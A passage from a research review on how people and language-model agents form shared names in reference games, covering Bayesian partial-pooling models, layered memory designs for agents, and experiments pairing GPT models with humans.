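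When the original partners met again, they went straight back to "bell bottom" and "the anchor". If speakers simply repeated the word they had used most recently, the first director would have continued with "anchor". The memory-cue account explains her return well, since the old partner and the figure together would bring back the old name. It explains less well how she spoke to the newcomer. She remembered the bell bottoms and mentioned them, but added "maybe", as if she did not expect the new partner to see the figure that way.

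In their "one-bit" account (2010), Alexia Galati and Susan Brennan propose that a speaker can often keep track of a partner through the answers to yes-or-no questions, such as "Have I talked about this with her before?" or "Can she see what I'm doing?" Each answer is one bit, which the speaker can work out once, store with the rest of the episode and reuse with almost no effort. In an experiment by Jiwon Hwang and colleagues (2015), Korean speakers read English words to a native English speaker, including pairs like "bib" and "bip" whose final sounds do not contrast in Korean. The Korean speakers took longer to start speaking the first time their partner needed to hear such a difference. When a similar need arose later, they started as quickly as they did with other words.

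Horton and Brennan regard the two accounts as compatible, because resonance could retrieve a stored yes or no just as it retrieves a name. They accept that people sometimes reason at length about a partner's knowledge, as when one speaker in a telephone conversation paused to wonder whether the listener had ever met a certain friend. But they doubt that people could do this for every phrase.

The accounts make different predictions when a partner was in the room but lacks the relevant knowledge, or has the knowledge without having been there, as with some of Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's matchers. Neither those who watched on a monitor nor those who did an unrelated task were in the room while the names were developing, so their faces should have been equally poor cues. Yet directors used 23 words per figure with the monitor group and 30 with the unrelated-task group, and half of the names they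 gave the monitor group were definite, compared with a tenth for the other. Matchers who had sat behind the director were in the room but received the longest descriptions of all. A single fact about the matcher, "he has seen which figure I mean", explains most of these differences. It does not explain the advantage of sitting at the table over watching the monitor, which suggests that speakers also judge how sure they can be of that fact.

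Barr and colleagues (2014) also found evidence for memory cues. People heard names like "Kevin", spoken either by a friend who knew the same Kevin or by a stranger, and identified the right person faster when the friend spoke. The advantage was no smaller when the friend was only quoting someone who did not know that Kevin, although a listener reasoning about whose message it was should then have ignored the friend's voice. Like the early benefit in the meta-analysis, the effect soon faded.

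Kronmüller and Barr had also shown in 2007 that mental effort influences the two partner effects differently. They asked some listeners to remember a string of digits while following instructions. These listeners began to allow for a newcomer using a different name only after 2,400 milliseconds, compared with about 900 for listeners who had no digits to remember. A later analysis found that remembering digits did not reduce the early benefit of hearing an old name from its original speaker, though the researchers chose the time window for that analysis after seeing the data.

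The results fit a fast memory cue followed by a slower, more effortful use of what the partner knows, but they don't show how detailed the speaker's memory of that knowledge has to be. In most experiments the partner knows either all the names or none, so the speaker needs to remember only one yes-or-no fact. A better test would use a partner who had learned half the names, with the known and unknown names mixed together. Speakers who chose the right form for each figure without slowing down would need a record for each name, while a single fact would be enough if they treated the partner as knowing all the names or none.

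### Memory over days, and memory without episodes

Most of these experiments establish a name and test it in the same session, so they don't show whether two strangers would still say "stair climber" to each other a week later. Stellmann and Brennan's pairs kept their names through four rounds with somebody else, which tests interference more than the passage of time. The study with "Kevin" shows that a name's association with a particular voice can outlast a laboratory visit. But friends have used such names many times and in many places, whereas a new pair may have used theirs for half an hour.

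Work on amnesia suggests that the names can last even if a person can't recall agreeing on them. Melissa Duff and colleagues (2006) studied people with damage to the hippocampus, which is needed to form new memories of events. Each played a tangram game with a familiar partner in several sessions over two days. Their descriptions became shorter and more stable from round to round, much as healthy pairs' did. In a later study (2011), Duff's group found that people with this kind of amnesia were less consistent in saying "the" before a name they had already established.

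So people seem to learn a label through repeated use, even without a clear memory of the conversation behind it. Signaling that the label is already shared may depend more on remembering that conversation. However, the partners in the 2006 study had normal memories and could have reminded the person with amnesia of a name by using it. The pairs' success is therefore more direct evidence of what the two people could do together than of what the person with amnesia had stored.

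### What an agent has to keep

To use the analyst's "clean file" as people would, an agent needs to know the name, what it refers to, and that the name belongs to its work with her. It also needs to know whether each person it talks to has seen what the name refers to. If the person has, the agent can say "the clean file". If not, or if the agent has no record either way, it should begin with "the March sales table without the duplicate rows", even if it has used the short name a hundred times. Nothing in the experiments requires the agent to store what the analyst believes about its beliefs.

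An agent needs to know who its partner is when it looks up a name, just as a person does when they see a familiar face. Without that cue, Stellmann and Brennan's director would have had two names for one tangram and no way to choose between them. An agent that searches its notes only by similarity has a similar problem. People also make this kind of mistake when their partners or situations resemble each other, and agents make similar errors about who said what.

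A plain yes or no about whether someone knows a name will sometimes be too coarse. Suppose the analyst's manager was copied on the messages in which "the clean file" got its name. She is like the matcher at the monitor, who had access to everything but may not have been paying attention. A colleague who wrote in the same thread and opened the file is more like the matcher at the table. If an agent recorded how each of them learned the name, it could treat them differently and give the manager a few extra words of explanation the first time.

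People are also an imperfect example for agents to copy. A listener who half expects anyone to use a familiar name will usually be right in a room with two or three others. An agent that serves thousands of people can't rely on that expectation in the same way, and how well a name worked with one person isn't enough to decide whether to use it with the next.

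## When should a convention carry over to someone new?

Suppose the agent has used the name "the clean file" with the analyst for a month when a second analyst, new to the company, asks for the March totals. The agent could start with the short name, the full description, or something in between. Hawkins and colleagues built CHAI (Continual Hierarchical Adaptation through Inference), a formal model of how people make this choice. In the model, a speaker is unsure what words mean to a partner and learns from the partner's responses. The speaker then uses what several partners have in common to form expectations about the next one.

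### Why an unsure speaker says more

The speaker weighs how well a phrase is likely to work against the effort of producing it. The utility of a phrase, a measure of how good a choice it is, is

(1 − *w*) × log(chance the listener picks the target) − *w* × cost.

The cost is the number of words, and *w*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the speaker cares about being brief. Because the speaker doesn't know what the words mean to the listener, she averages the utility over the possible meanings, giving more weight to the more likely ones. She usually chooses the phrase with the highest average.

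In an example from the paper, a speaker wants a listener to pick a square rather than a circle. She has two suitable words and thinks each has a 55% chance of meaning "square" to the listener and a 45% chance of meaning "circle". She can say one word or both. If she says both and they conflict, the listener has to guess.

The table compares her options now and once she is 95% sure of each word. The utilities use the paper's value for *w*, 0.24, natural logarithms, and the illustrative assumption that listeners act on what the words mean to them 99% of the time.

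| How sure the speaker is of each word | What she says | Points to the square | Tells the listener nothing | Points to the circle | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | One word | 55% | 0% | 45% | −1.82 |
| 55% | Both words | 30% | 50% | 20% | −1.45 |
| 95% | One word | 95% | 0% | 5% | −0.42 |
| 95% | Both words | 90% | 10% | under 1% | −0.55 |

At 55%, saying both words is better, although it doesn't make the listener any more likely to pick the square. The words agree on the square 30% of the time and leave her to guess 50% of the time, and half of those guesses are right, which again makes 55%. The advantage comes from the logarithm, which is about −0.7 for a one-in-two chance and about −4.6 for a one-in-a-hundred chance, so misleading the listener is much worse than leaving her to guess. Saying both words cuts the risk of misleading her from 45% to 20%, which justifies the extra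 word.

Each correct choice by the listener makes the speaker surer of both words. By the time she is 95% sure, using one word carries little risk, and the second is no longer worth the effort. In 1,000 simulated pairs, descriptions shrank from about 1.5 words to one. Which word survives is random, because the speaker tends to stay with whichever one she first happens to use alone.

This explanation fits several of the human results. Hupet and Chantraine's speakers had no listener, so they never got the responses that would have made them more certain, and their descriptions didn't shorten. Hawkins and colleagues add that speakers continue to use long descriptions when they learn that the listener keeps making mistakes.

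The example is less realistic about why long descriptions help. In a tangram game, a second detail often makes the right choice more likely, because a listener who is unsure about "ice skater" can look for the raised leg. In the simulations, a word is either true or false of an object, so two words can only agree or conflict. The paper treats this as a limitation and suggests that meanings which apply to an object to some degree would better capture the value of extra detail.

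### Beliefs about one partner and about everyone

The model has two levels of belief. φₖ (phi) stands for what words mean to one partner, *k*. Θ (theta) stands for what they mean across the community, including how much people differ. After some interaction with partner *k*, the speaker has a record, Dₖ, of what she meant, what she said and what the partner chose. She updates both beliefs together using Bayes' rule:

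P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) × P(φₖ | Θ) × P(Θ).

The left side is how likely a pair of beliefs is, given the record. The symbol "∝" means "is proportional to". On the right, P(Dₖ | φₖ) is how well a possible set of meanings explains what this partner did, P(φₖ | Θ) is how common those meanings would be in a given community, and P(Θ) is what the speaker already believed about the community.

A speaker has no record of past interactions with a new partner, so they rely on what they expect people in the community to understand. As the record grows, it can outweigh those expectations. In the paper's example, a doctor can expect almost any patient to understand "dog" but should be much less sure that a new patient will understand "sclerotic aorta" than that a new colleague will.

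The same update also changes what the speaker believes about the community, though one partner can't change those beliefs much. An odd word might be common in the community or peculiar to that person, and the speaker needs evidence from other partners to tell which. If they use the same word, she can expect it from strangers. If each uses a different word, she learns that usage varies and that she should explain what she means.

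### Count partners, not uses

Statisticians distinguish three ways to use evidence from several people. Complete pooling treats all of it as if it came from one person. The no-pooling approach keeps separate beliefs about each person, so they don't help predict what a stranger will do. Partial pooling, which CHAI uses, also keeps beliefs about each person but combines them to form expectations about someone new.

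An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose each analyst at a company always uses the same word for a table without duplicates, either "clean" or "final". The agent doesn't know what share say "clean", so it starts by treating every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Then one analyst says "clean" ten times. What is the chance that the next analyst also says "clean"?

Under no pooling, the chance is still 1/2, because nothing the agent has learned applies to anyone else. Under complete pooling, the ten uses count as ten independent pieces of evidence about the company. When all *n* pieces agree, the chance that the next one will agree is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which here is 11/12.

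Under partial pooling, the agent has evidence about only one analyst, so *n* is 1 and the chance is 2/3. Her other nine uses of "clean" add no evidence about the rest of the company, because she never switches and would have said it all ten times regardless of what her colleagues say.

| What the agent has heard | No pooling | Partial pooling | Complete pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst says "clean" once | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
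| One analyst says "clean" ten times | 1/2 | 2/3 | 11/12 |
| Three analysts say "clean" ten times each | 1/2 | 4/5 | 31/32 |
| Two analysts say "clean" five times each, and one says "final" 30 times | 1/2 | 3/5 | 11/42 |

In the last row, complete pooling makes "final" the better guess for a stranger only because the analyst who says it talks to the agent more. Partial pooling also takes into account that two of the three analysts say "clean".

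Real people sometimes switch words, so hearing an analyst repeat one gives the agent a little more information by ruling out a slip. But in this example, however often one analyst repeats a word, the chance that a stranger also uses it can't rise above 2/3. The agent can learn whether she is typical only from other people, so when deciding whether to use a name with a stranger, it should count how many partners have used the name, not how many times it has heard it.

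How much the agent can infer about a stranger from each partner depends on how alike it expects people to be. If it has good reason to think that nearly everyone at the company uses the same word, even if it doesn't yet know which, then one analyst's choice is strong evidence of what a stranger will use. For example, with a beta prior whose parameters are both 0.1, a stranger has an 11/12 chance of using the same word as the one analyst observed so far.

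The partners also need to be independent. If the agent itself introduced "clean" to three analysts, their use of the word mostly shows that people accept it when the agent explains it. It is much weaker evidence that a fourth analyst will understand the word without an explanation.

### Three partners in a row

Hawkins and colleagues tested partial pooling with 92 people, recruited online and split into 23 groups of four. Each person played a reference game with the other three members in turn. The pairs typed descriptions of the same four tangrams for 16 trials, covering each figure once in each of four rounds, and swapped roles between rounds. After every trial, both players saw the target and the listener's choice. Each partner had an avatar in a different color, so players knew when they had a new partner.

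Under complete pooling, messages shouldn't get longer when the partner changes. Under no pooling, they should start out equally long with every new partner. Under partial pooling, they should get longer at each change but start out shorter with each successive partner.

Hawkins, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Respect the code*, repeated this part of the experiment with 132 people in 33 groups. The regression coefficients in the table, from both experiments, describe changes in the logarithm of message length. The percentages assume natural logarithms.

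| Change in message length | 23 groups | 33 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Each further round with the same partner | −0.19 (17% shorter) | −0.25 (22% shorter) |
| From the last round with one partner to the first with the next | +0.43 (54% longer) | +0.50 (65% longer) |
| First messages to each successive partner | −0.20 (18% shorter) | −0.16 (15% shorter) |

All six effects were statistically significant and fit the pattern that partial pooling predicts. In an earlier study that Hawkins and colleagues discuss, Nicolas Fay and colleagues (2010) found something similar with drawings. Members of eight-person communities at first started afresh with each new partner, but later began with drawings closer to those they had settled on before. That study had only four communities.

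In the 23 groups, players who were not currently paired with each other also became more likely to use some of the same words for a figure. Complete pooling predicts this too, but it also predicts that agreement within pairs will drop at the first change of partner, because people carry over words that the new partner doesn't share. In simulations of complete pooling, agreement fell from 99% to 85%. The experiment showed no sign of such a drop, although a small one could be hard to detect in 23 groups.

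The researchers simulated each model over a wide range of settings for how strictly speakers choose the best phrase, how much they value brevity and how quickly they discount old evidence. Only partial pooling consistently produced both longer messages after a change of partner and shorter first messages over time across these settings. But the researchers didn't fit the models to the players' messages, so the comparison doesn't show how closely partial pooling matches the actual message lengths.

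Practice could also explain part of the result. If people get better at describing tangrams, their first messages will shorten even if they learn nothing about the community. Practice without pooling would then produce the same message lengths as partial pooling. Hawkins and colleagues accept that message length alone can't rule this out. Their best evidence against it is that members of each group converged on similar descriptions, which differed between groups. Practice alone wouldn't cause that pattern.

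An experiment with 163 pairs, *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), gives another reason to doubt that practice explains most of the improvement. Pairs improved on tangrams they had already discussed together, but didn't improve on others merely because those came later in the session. However, the experiment tested new figures and didn't test new partners.

### When two shorthands meet

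The speakers in these experiments talked to one person at a time. Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, studied speakers addressing two people who had learned different names.

In one experiment, pairs of students acted as small "firms". Both members of a firm had the same 16 photographs of offices. The manager described eight of them in a set order, and the employee had to pick them out. The faster they finished, the more they earned. They swapped roles each round, and over 20 rounds the average time fell from 249 seconds to 48.

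One pair started with a long description of a photograph of three people looking at charts on two computers and ended up calling it "PowerPoint". Another pair called the same photograph "Guy hunching". A third named a picture after a professor whose class both were taking.

The experimenters then merged the firms. A manager from one firm described the pictures to their old employee and to an employee from another firm at the same time. In the first round after the merger, the average time jumped to 130 seconds. The new employee needed 146 seconds, but the old one also slowed down, to 114. By the fourth round, both took about 80 seconds. In the last five of the ten rounds after the merger, they averaged 61 seconds, still slower than the 52 seconds that the separate firms had averaged in their last five.

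Group size doesn't explain the delay, because five groups that had three members from the start were as fast as the pairs. At 130 seconds, the merged firms were still much faster than the original pairs had been in their first round, perhaps because everyone now knew the pictures and had practice describing them.

The participants underestimated how long the merged firm would take. They made their predictions before the merger, after seeing both firms' times. Their average prediction was 69 seconds, but the actual average was 86, and 33 of the 43 predictions were too low.

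Some participants blamed each other after employees joined another firm. These employees rated their old manager's competence 6.7 on a nine-point scale and their new manager's 4.8. In one session, the manager called a picture "coffee mugs" and the new employee called it "cupboard in back". When she asked about a cupboard, the manager replied, "I don't know, just look for the coffee mugs!"

An agent in a group chat with the analyst and a colleague is in the manager's position. If it says only "the clean file", the colleague may open the wrong table. Giving the full description every time wastes the analyst's time. The agent could give both forms once ("the clean file, meaning the March sales table without the duplicate rows") and use the short name after that. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark saw no director do this, so an agent could do better than people usually do.

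Another risk, judging by the ratings, is that a user who doesn't know the agent learned its vocabulary from someone else will conclude that the agent is bad at its job, when it is only using the wrong name.

### Groups between one partner and everyone

A new analyst on the same team is more likely to know "the clean file" than someone in the legal department, but CHAI's two-level model predicts no difference between them. Hawkins, Liu and colleagues added a level for the group, so that each partner's meanings come from a distribution for their group, and each group's distribution comes from one for the whole population. A name that several members of a group share should then carry over to new members more readily than to outsiders.

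The 33 groups in their experiment were arbitrary teams labeled "red" or "blue". After playing with all three teammates, each person described the four tangrams once more for a new member of their own team and for a new member of the other team. These descriptions averaged 8.0 words for their own team and 8.9 for the other. Players' first descriptions had averaged 9.4 words for the first partner, 8.3 for the second and 7.3 for the third.

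People therefore wrote to outsiders almost as if they were starting over, but they didn't fully trust their shorthand with a new teammate either. If they had treated the new teammate like a fourth partner, we would expect fewer than 7.3 words. The model had predicted a larger drop for teammates. A shared team color may be too weak a reason to expect a stranger to know the team's names, and the new teammate was only hypothetical.

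The researchers then showed the descriptions to people who had not played, to test whether the longer ones were easier to understand. These readers did slightly better with descriptions meant for the other team, but only when the writer had written those first. That effect was barely significant, and the experiment gives little reason to think the extra word helped much.

Real groups can matter more, and people can recognize them quickly. Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark (1987) paired people who had lived in New York with people who had never been there, and asked them to describe pictures of the city's landmarks to each other. According to Hawkins, Liu and colleagues, people could tell from a stranger's first few remarks whether the stranger knew the city, and they adjusted their descriptions. An agent can often do the same. If a new user mentions "the March dedupe" before the agent has explained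 anything, they probably know the project.

A name also spreads only when more people have a reason to use it. Hawkins and colleagues point out that English speakers share words like "tree" and "maple" but not names for the individual trees in their yards, because strangers rarely need to discuss them. A few famous trees, such as the giant sequoia General Sherman, do have widely known names.

They tested a small version of this idea with pairs who communicated using invented words like "niwa". Pairs who always had to distinguish objects that differed only in fine detail, such as two shades of blue, mostly ended up with a separate word for each of the eight objects. Among pairs who never had to do this, the most common result was four general words, for red, blue, striped and spotted.

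This experiment studied only pairs, so extending the result to communities is the researchers' inference, though it is plausible in the agent's case. "The clean file" names one table in one project, and most of the company will never ask for that table. Even if three people on the project use the name, the agent has little reason to expect it from anyone else. Calling any deduplicated table "clean" could be useful in every department, so that habit has a better chance of spreading.

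### What the model leaves out

The simulations use tiny vocabularies. With two objects and four words, each meaning exactly one object, there are only 16 possible dictionaries. With the 12 tangrams of the classic game and 100 words, the number of possible dictionaries has 108 digits. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that exact calculation becomes impossible as vocabularies grow, so a real system can only approximate the model.

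The model also relies on clear feedback, since both parties learn after every trial what the speaker meant and what the listener chose. But the analyst may never find out that the agent added up the wrong table. If she thanks it and moves on, the agent will count a failure as a success and become surer of the wrong meaning. Even with full feedback, a mistake can lead the two parties to different conclusions, because the listener learns what the speaker meant by the word and the speaker learns how the listener understood it.

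The model is given each partner's identity, and the group version is also given each partner's team. An agent may not know either. Two people may share an account, and in the worked example they would count as one very inconsistent partner. One person may also use separate work and private accounts, and would then count as two partners.

Finally, both parties in the model adapt in the same way. The paper notes that in real conversations one side may have to adapt more, for instance because of differences in status or ability, and leaves this for later work. Users may reasonably expect an agent to learn their words and not the other way round. But the agent's wording can still influence them, especially if the agent talks to everyone in the company.

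### Separate memories, one store or layers

The three kinds of pooling resemble three ways to organize an agent's memory. A separate memory for each user is like no pooling, a single memory shared by all users is like complete pooling, and a memory with personal and shared layers comes closest to partial pooling.

These arrangements differ in who can use an item, and a single database can support any of them. *AIM* (2026), a memory system for several users and agents, keeps all its records in one index but marks each as public or private, and only the owner can see the private ones.

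*Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) compared these designs directly. The researchers simulated five users working with seven agents on programming and spreadsheet tasks. Each user had preferences about a summary document, such as its filename and date format, and stated them only in the first of three rounds. The researchers measured how many more tasks the agents solved than agents without memory, and how often the agents still followed the preferences in later rounds.

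The MIXUA system has four layers: one for each user-agent pair, one for each user, one for each agent, and one for everyone.

| Memory design | Gain in tasks solved (percentage points) | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each combination of user and agent | 4.3 | 80% |
| Separate for each user | 8.8 | 37% |
| One store for everyone | 11.5 | 11% |
| Four layers (four versions) | 13 to 16 | 80% to 90% |

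Among the undivided designs, the single store helped most with tasks, but agents using it followed users' preferences no more often than agents with no memory. Agents with a separate memory for each user also did poorly at following preferences, probably because the simulated users could want different things from different agents.

The layered system still gained 13.1 points when the researchers cut its text to less than 60% of what the single store supplied, so the extra text it normally gave the agents doesn't fully explain its advantage. All the users were simulated and their preferences were simple rules that a program could check, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well such a system would handle a name like "the clean file".

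Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, present ShareMem, a system that shares procedures among users but keeps each user's preferences in that user's own memory. In their example, many employees could use the same coding procedure but may not want the naming convention of the person who wrote it. The shared version specifies which preference to look up, and the agent gets the value from the current user's memory.

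Across four language models, ShareMem raised the share of correct steps in a web navigation test by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points over memory without sharing. In a coding test, the gain was 0.2 to 2.9 points, and agents that were also given other users' preferences scored lower than ShareMem with every model.

ShareMem's approach would suit names that vary from person to person. If five analysts each have a different name for the version of a table they trust, the agent shouldn't use any of those names with a sixth analyst. But it has learned that analysts tend to have such a name, so it can ask the sixth for hers. In CHAI's terms, the agent has learned how much people vary, which is part of Θ.

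Neither system does partial pooling in the full sense, because neither uses the number of people who share a name to calculate what a stranger is likely to understand. In MIXUA, a language model reviews the entries after each round and can move them between layers based on who it judges would benefit. Entries that come from protected personal information can never leave their owner's layers. If three analysts' use of "clean" were stored as personal information, MIXUA could not combine the three entries to form an expectation about a fourth analyst. A system could keep only a count, such as "three of four analysts say 'clean'", but in a small team even a count may reveal who says what.

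*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, proposes that writing an item to shared memory may keep or narrow its scope but must never silently widen it. This rule is compatible with partial pooling if widening is a deliberate step. The agent would keep "the clean file" in the analyst's own memory and propose it for the team only after several people had used the phrase without learning it from the agent.

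Sharing a convention only within a team would require a team layer in memory, which MIXUA doesn't have. Wang and colleagues note that a lesson that holds for one team has to go either in a single user's memory, where it reaches too few people, or in the memory for everyone, where it reaches too many.

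## Do language models form conventions with the people they talk to?

A memory with personal and shared layers is useful only if the agent and its user form conventions worth storing, as the analyst and her agent did with "the clean file". Researchers have tested whether real models form such conventions by having them play reference games with people and with each other. The models accept images as well as text, so they can process the figures used in the games.

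### Following a shorthand without producing one

Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, ran an early test with five models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. They used records of 54 games in which a person, the director, described the same four similar photographs six times to a partner, the matcher. In some runs the model was the matcher and received the human director's messages, which got shorter from round to round. In others the model was the director and GPT-4 was the matcher.

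GPT-4 matched messages to photographs fairly well. When it saw each message without the earlier ones, its accuracy fell from 87.5% in the first round to 83.8% in the last, presumably because the human shorthand became harder to interpret. GPT-4 and Claude both reached 100% when they had the history and saw the photographs once with fixed labels. Some of that gain may have come from linking repeated words to a repeated label without looking at the photographs. When the researchers shuffled the photographs before every message, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 91.2%.

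As directors, none of the models shortened their descriptions without being told to. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer ones as the game went on, and the other two models mostly repeated themselves. Hua and Artzi then made the instructions more and more explicit. The three stronger models shortened their messages when told to, but they kept introducing new words. A director who switches from "the dog on the red sofa" to "the spaniel" saves words, but the matcher has to work out the reference again. The models resembled human directors only when the instructions also told them to reuse words from their earlier messages and to keep a message once it could get no shorter.

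Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models as overhearers in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*. The models read transcripts of ten human pairs who had matched pictures of dogs and baskets over four rounds, and tried to pick out the same pictures. The original matchers had made no errors, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged between 46% and 77% accuracy, depending on the round and the pictures.

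Reading more of a pair's conversation helped these models only a little. When GPT-4o started from the first round, it gained about 2 percentage points per round with pictures of baskets and 3 with pictures of dogs. No model improved reliably with both kinds of picture from every starting point. Telling GPT-4o the right answers after each round made no significant difference, and giving it all four transcripts at once lowered its accuracy in the last round by 20 to 26 points. In Schober and Clark's 1989 experiment, human overhearers improved from about 80% to 90% over four rounds, but the comparison is loose because they heard different conversations.

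### Fifty rounds with GPT-5

Unlike the two studies above, *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) let a model and a person build a shorthand together. The study used GPT-5 and 109 students. Each pair described ten tangrams five times, for 50 rounds in all, and swapped roles after every round. The director sent one message describing the target, the matcher chose a figure, and both then saw the target and the choice. The researchers didn't tell the students whether their partner was a person.

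| Pair | Accuracy, first to last block of ten rounds | Words per description, first to last block | Descriptions based only on a comparison ("the ice skater") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 68% |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | about 30 in the last block | 24% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | 5% |

The two copies of GPT-5 started badly but reached 86% accuracy by the second block, and they ended up more accurate than the human pairs. By the last block, the wording of their successive descriptions of a figure overlapped about twice as much as in human pairs, but the descriptions hardly got shorter.

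Jones and colleagues point out that people find speaking and listening tiring, whereas a model has no built-in reason to be brief. In CHAI, such a model would be a speaker with *w*, the weight on brevity, close to zero. It would keep using both words for the square even after learning that one was enough.

A second experiment, with 142 students, showed that message length doesn't explain why the mixed pairs did so poorly. The researchers rewrote GPT-5's instructions so that it would compare figures to things, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. For example, a description that first mentioned a leaping dancer's diamond head, raised arm and skinny leg might end as "leaping dancer". With this prompt, messages in mixed pairs were as short as those between people, and 59% of the students with a GPT-5 partner thought it was a person, compared with 12%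 under the original prompt.

Accuracy in the mixed pairs rose slightly but stayed far below that of human pairs. Overlap in wording did not rise reliably and was also lower than in human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt were brief, consistent and highly accurate. The researchers had refined the prompt by running games between copies of GPT-5, which makes this result less surprising and means the prompt may suit a GPT-5 partner better than a human one.

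Another possible explanation is that GPT-5 made little use of feedback when it described figures to a person. In most kinds of pair, directors kept more of the previous wording for a figure if it had led to the right choice. People did this with both kinds of partner, and GPT-5 did it with another GPT-5. But when GPT-5 described figures to a person under the original prompt, its wording was about as likely to change after a success as after a failure, even though it saw after every round whether the person had understood.

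That can't be the whole explanation either, because GPT-5 kept more of the wording that had worked with people under the second prompt, and the mixed pairs still lagged. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need compatible ways of seeing the figures to begin with. Two copies of one model have this, and two people have it to a lesser degree. If a student writes "ice skater" and GPT-5 sees a diamond above two triangles, a brief message does little to help GPT-5 identify the figure.

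### Would a stranger's words have matched as well?

Two partners who use the same words may have learned them from each other, or may have chosen them separately because they were looking at the same figure and speak in similar ways. The second explanation is a serious problem when both partners are copies of one model. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* using pseudo-pairs, which are artificial pairs assembled from the records of different real pairs.

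They compared 42 human pairs from an existing collection of spoken tangram games with 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents playing a typed version. Each board held 20 pieces. A director described one piece, the matcher could ask questions before choosing, and the two swapped roles after a correct choice. The researchers built the pseudo-pairs as follows:

1. Take a round in which one real pair, A, discussed a certain figure.
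2. Search another pair, B, for a round about the same figure at nearly the same point in the game. The two rounds can be at most two places apart, and they should if possible have a similar number of turns and the same outcome.
3. Join the two into one round of a pseudo-pair. Both contributors have talked about such figures before, but not with each other.
4. Do the same for A's other rounds, always drawing on pair B.
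5. Find the expressions that both members of the pseudo-pair used, treating near-equivalents such as "the angular piece" and "angular shape" as one, and measure how many turns contain at least one of them.

Real pairs should have more such turns than pseudo-pairs if partners get their words from each other, but about as many if the words come from the figures, the task or the model's general habits.

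About one turn in five in the real human pairs contained a shared expression. The odds of this were 6.85 times as high as in human pseudo-pairs (95% interval 6.51 to 7.20), which implies a rate of roughly one turn in 28 for the pseudo-pairs. More than half of the 21 human pseudo-pairs had no shared expressions.

For GPT-5, the average was 98% in both real pairs and pseudo-pairs. The odds ratio was 1.26 (interval 0.99 to 1.61), where 1 means no difference, so the result is consistent with shared history having either no effect or a small one. An agent that had never met its partner would have used nearly the same words, such as "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch".

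The measure makes it hard to detect a difference between real agent pairs and pseudo-pairs. The agents' turns averaged about 59 words or word pieces, compared with 7 for people, so almost any turn was bound to contain something the partner had also said. Real agent pairs scored 98%, which left little room for shared history to raise the figure. A second measure, based on how much shared wording each pair produced over time, did show slightly more sharing in real agent pairs than in pseudo-pairs during the middle of the game. The human ratio may also be inflated, because real human pairs played about 78 rounds each and the pseudo-pairs contained about 10, which gave real partners many more chances to accumulate shared expressions.

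The change in length is easier to interpret. Between the first and second time a piece came up, human directors shortened their descriptions from 29 words to 15, while GPT-5 went from 72 to 69. The agents had few chances to shorten their descriptions later, since a piece came up only 1.72 times per session on average, but people had already cut theirs by almost half at the first repetition.

Jones and colleagues had no pseudo-pair control, so the high overlap between their copies of GPT-5 could also reflect a common vocabulary. A common vocabulary explains their accuracy less well, because the copies would not have begun at 56% if they had understood each other's wording from the start. They must have learned something during the game, perhaps which figure each description referred to. A pair of agents may need its history to find the right figure, even if it describes the figure in words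 that any copy of the model would use. Researchers could test this by replacing one agent after the fourth block with a copy that has played with a different partner, as Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark did with people, and seeing whether accuracy falls.

### Why AI pairs improve in one study and get worse in another

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AI pairs became less accurate with practice. In each pair, a director described 12 baskets, one at a time, to a matcher who chose from 18. Partners could chat freely and kept the same roles for four rounds. Human pairs improved from 80% accuracy to over 90% and used fewer words each round. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents fell from 92% to 77%. They used about three times as many words as people did in the first round, and their word count didn't drop in later rounds.

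Pairs in which GPT-5.2 directed a person did worst. Their accuracy began at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points a round. In later rounds, the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or described the wrong basket. It also added new details to descriptions that had already worked. When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than in any other kind of pair and did not improve.

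*TRACE* (2026) reports another negative result from Zhao and Conwell (2025), who tested pairs of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on tangrams. Human pairs' scores rose from 78% to 96% over six rounds, but the AI pairs formed no comparable conventions.

Some members of the Jones and Zeng teams then worked together to find out why their results differed. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play 40 games with the baskets. Half the games used a prompt that asked the director to be "concise but informative". The other half used a blunt prompt based on Jones and colleagues' second prompt, which demanded one or two words in later rounds.

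| | Jones and colleagues | Zeng, Li and colleagues | Wang, Mishra and colleagues | Zeng, Paige and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 |
| Items | 10 tangrams | 12 baskets | 20 tangram pieces | 12 baskets |
| Roles | Swap every round | Fixed | Swap after a correct choice | Fixed |
| Matcher can ask questions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model still sees pictures from past rounds | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
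| Accuracy of AI pairs | 56% to 99% | 92% to 77% | 95% of rounds | High with both prompts |

The prompts account for the difference in length. With the gentler prompt, GPT-5.2 pairs used about 1,250 words a round and GPT-5.5 pairs about 710, and these totals fell only modestly over time. The blunt prompt cut them by 63% and 76%, respectively. GPT-5.5 directors used about five words per basket in the first round and fewer than three in the fifth, with labels like "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye", and accuracy stayed high.

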